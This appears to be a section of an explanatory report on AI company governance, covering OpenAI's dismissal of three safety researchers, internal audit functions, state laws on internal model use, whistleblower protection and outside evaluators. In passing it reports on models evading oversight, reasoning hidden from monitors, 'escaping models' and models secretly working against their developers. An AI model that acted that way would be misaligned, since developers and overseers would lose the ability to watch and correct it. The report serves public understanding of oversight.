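Executives have to reject some warnings, and after an accident people tend to remember just the ones that came true. A company can still require anyone who overrules a safety objection to write down the reason and send it to the technical authority. This takes ten minutes and would let the authority notice if objections were always overruled to meet the release date.

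### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the Times published its report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

All three had spoken out about safety. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. By August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI were proposing that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

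The dismissals followed a leak investigation described in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September a news site claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the news site.

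The two sides disagree about nearly everything else:

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | They believe it was their safety work |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it | They never shared it outside the company |
| Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited the disappearing messages |
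| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason |
| Explanation | Employment matters are generally private | Nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled |

Wang says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the email almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. If both sides are telling the truth about the email, OpenAI either gave her the wrong reason or had another reason that it has not published.

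OpenAI said in a statement of 9 October, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter described, but it did not say what the breach was. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that the industry had to keep its models open to monitoring.

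On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. The members also pointed out that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

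OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Telling dissent from disloyalty

Korbak, Balesni and Wang objected under their own names, as dissenters do, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who objects openly can also leak secrets. A leaker may also sincerely want to make the company safer. The company therefore has to ask what the person did with confidential information, regardless of whether managers found their opinions annoying.

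Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Korbak says people across Silicon Valley consider them basic good practice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee leaked, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent employees turn the setting on. Finding it on raises the chance that the employee leaked to only about 14%. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared an innocent person, so a company that cares about leaks would do better to provide an approved channel that keeps a record.

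The rules on outside contacts seem to have been unclear, at least to the researchers. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he sent. Both could still have said more than they were supposed to. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers' letteralso asked the company to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody has to guess.

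A fair procedure could answer most of the other questions:

- The company tells the employee in writing which rule she broke, and when.
- Investigators check whether colleagues who did the same thing without criticising anyone kept their jobs.
- Someone who had no part in the earlier arguments reviews the decision and sees all the evidence, including anything too secret to publish.

The third step matters most at OpenAI. The company may have legal or ethical reasons not to publish its evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding good evidence or has none. A reviewer both sides trusted could examine the evidence in confidence.

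The dismissals can discourage other staff even if they were justified, because colleagues know only what is public. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang says she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. Both are in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a count of how many staff are afraid. But if they are right, the fear affects the first step in the earlier calculation, where silence blocks every route.

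OpenAI's critics and defenders are arguing about disclosure. Nobody has accused the three of degrading a model or a colleague's work, so even if OpenAI is right about them, they did not commit sabotage.

### Auditors on the payroll

*Internal auditors* work for a company but check other people's work and report to its board. Many large companies divide responsibility into what auditors call three lines. In the van company, the detector teams would be the first line because they create the risks and have to manage them. Security and safety specialists would be the second, setting rules and helping the teams follow them. The internal auditors would be the third and check both. For instance, they could test whether they can change a label in a test copy of the data without a second person's approval.

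The independence of outside checkers depends on things like who hires them, who sets their pay and who can cancel an audit. If the head of the programme controls these things, the checkers are in the same position as NASA's space shuttle safety staff before 2003.

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that internal auditors could find weak safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that they slow work down, that senior managers can co-opt them and that they need the skill to recognise a bad practice. Auditors with that skill are hard to find in AI, because the people best able to judge a training run are often those who designed it.

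The big AI companies have published more about their decision-makers than about their internal auditors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of safety staff makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he chooses decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. That committee comes fairly close to a technical authority, though it depends on the information that reaches it.

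Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised an outside review of the company's compliance roughly once a year. But Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He no doubt understood the models, but he would also have received complaints about research he led.

The European Commission's code of practice for advanced models asks signatories to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to provide internal assurance. Companies that sign it should therefore at least be able to name that person.

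### What the law says about internal models

Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them, and these models often have fewer safety filters. Three American states now have laws that cover such internal use.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of very large models, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Delaney and colleagues explain that the two laws have nearly identical wording on internal use. Both require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The largest developers must also send California a report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

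Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices companies describe. California keeps the quarterly reports private, and a single science adviser in the state's emergency office reviews them. SB 53 would not give the state power to make a company change anything, even if its report were alarming.

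Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits starting in January 2028. According to Transformer, auditors will check whether a company follows its safety plan, but not whether the plan is good. This could reward vague plans, because a company that promises "appropriate controls" would be less likely to fail an audit than one that promises two-person approval for every change to its model weights.

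Delaney and colleagues consider it less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. But companies that sign the code of practice must tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

These laws aim at disasters, so they reach some sabotage by insiders and miss most of it:

| Rule | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans under SB 53 and RAISE | Unauthorised changes to unreleased model weights, by insiders or outsiders | False labels or deleted data that enter through an approved training run |
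| Incident reports under SB 53 | Unauthorised changes to weights that lead to death or injury | Tampering that someone catches before anyone gets hurt |
| Illinois audits | Any control that the company put in its plan | Controls that it never promised |
| EU code of practice | Insider threats, including sabotage carried out by models | Companies that have not signed, and rivalry with no large-scale danger |

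None of the known cases would clearly have counted as a reportable incident under SB 53. The ByteDance intern admits stopping a colleague's program, but that changed no weights and injured nobody. The unauthorised edits to Grok changed its instructions rather than its weights. Transformer quotes a policy expert who thought even the Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify. The delivery van company's detector is far smaller than the models these laws cover, so the company would have no duties under them.

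Delaney and colleagues want companies to report much more about insiders than the law requires. Their template covers how many people can reach model weights, how many can use models without safety filters, and how the company responds when staff behave in worrying ways. They also ask companies to present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions. The insider details would go in a confidential annex, because a saboteur could use them. This is a sensible compromise, but the public would have to rely on regulators to understand what they receive, and California has only one adviser.

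### Whom the law protects

SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

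If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. OpenAI's three researchers had raised concerns internally, and some of those concerns might qualify for protection. But METR and other outside safety groups are not on California's list of recipients, so the law gives no special protection to messages sent to them. An engineer's report that a colleague may be spoiling a rival's detector would probably not be protected either, unless the damage threatened a catastrophe or broke the law.

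The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

Legal rights are of little use to employees who think they have signed them away. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that they had filed a complaint about restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*, 2024). SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop covered staff from making protected reports.

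### Assessors whom the companies invite

In September 2026 AI companies volunteered for more scrutiny than the law requires. Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would match this. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not enforceable in court. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

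Anthropic then agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but kept back some categories of information, such as the designs of its models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
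- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of models after training.

Critics thought this fell short of Altman's promise. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

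The approved list is a serious weakness if staff are as frightened as the dismissed researchers say, because a worried engineer may not want OpenAI to know that she has called. The terms on publication are better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

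Most of this work concerns what models might do. None of the four announced tasks is to check who can alter OpenAI's training data, or whether its logs match the approvals. An auditor could make both checks without learning how the models work, so OpenAI would have less reason to worry about exposing its secrets.
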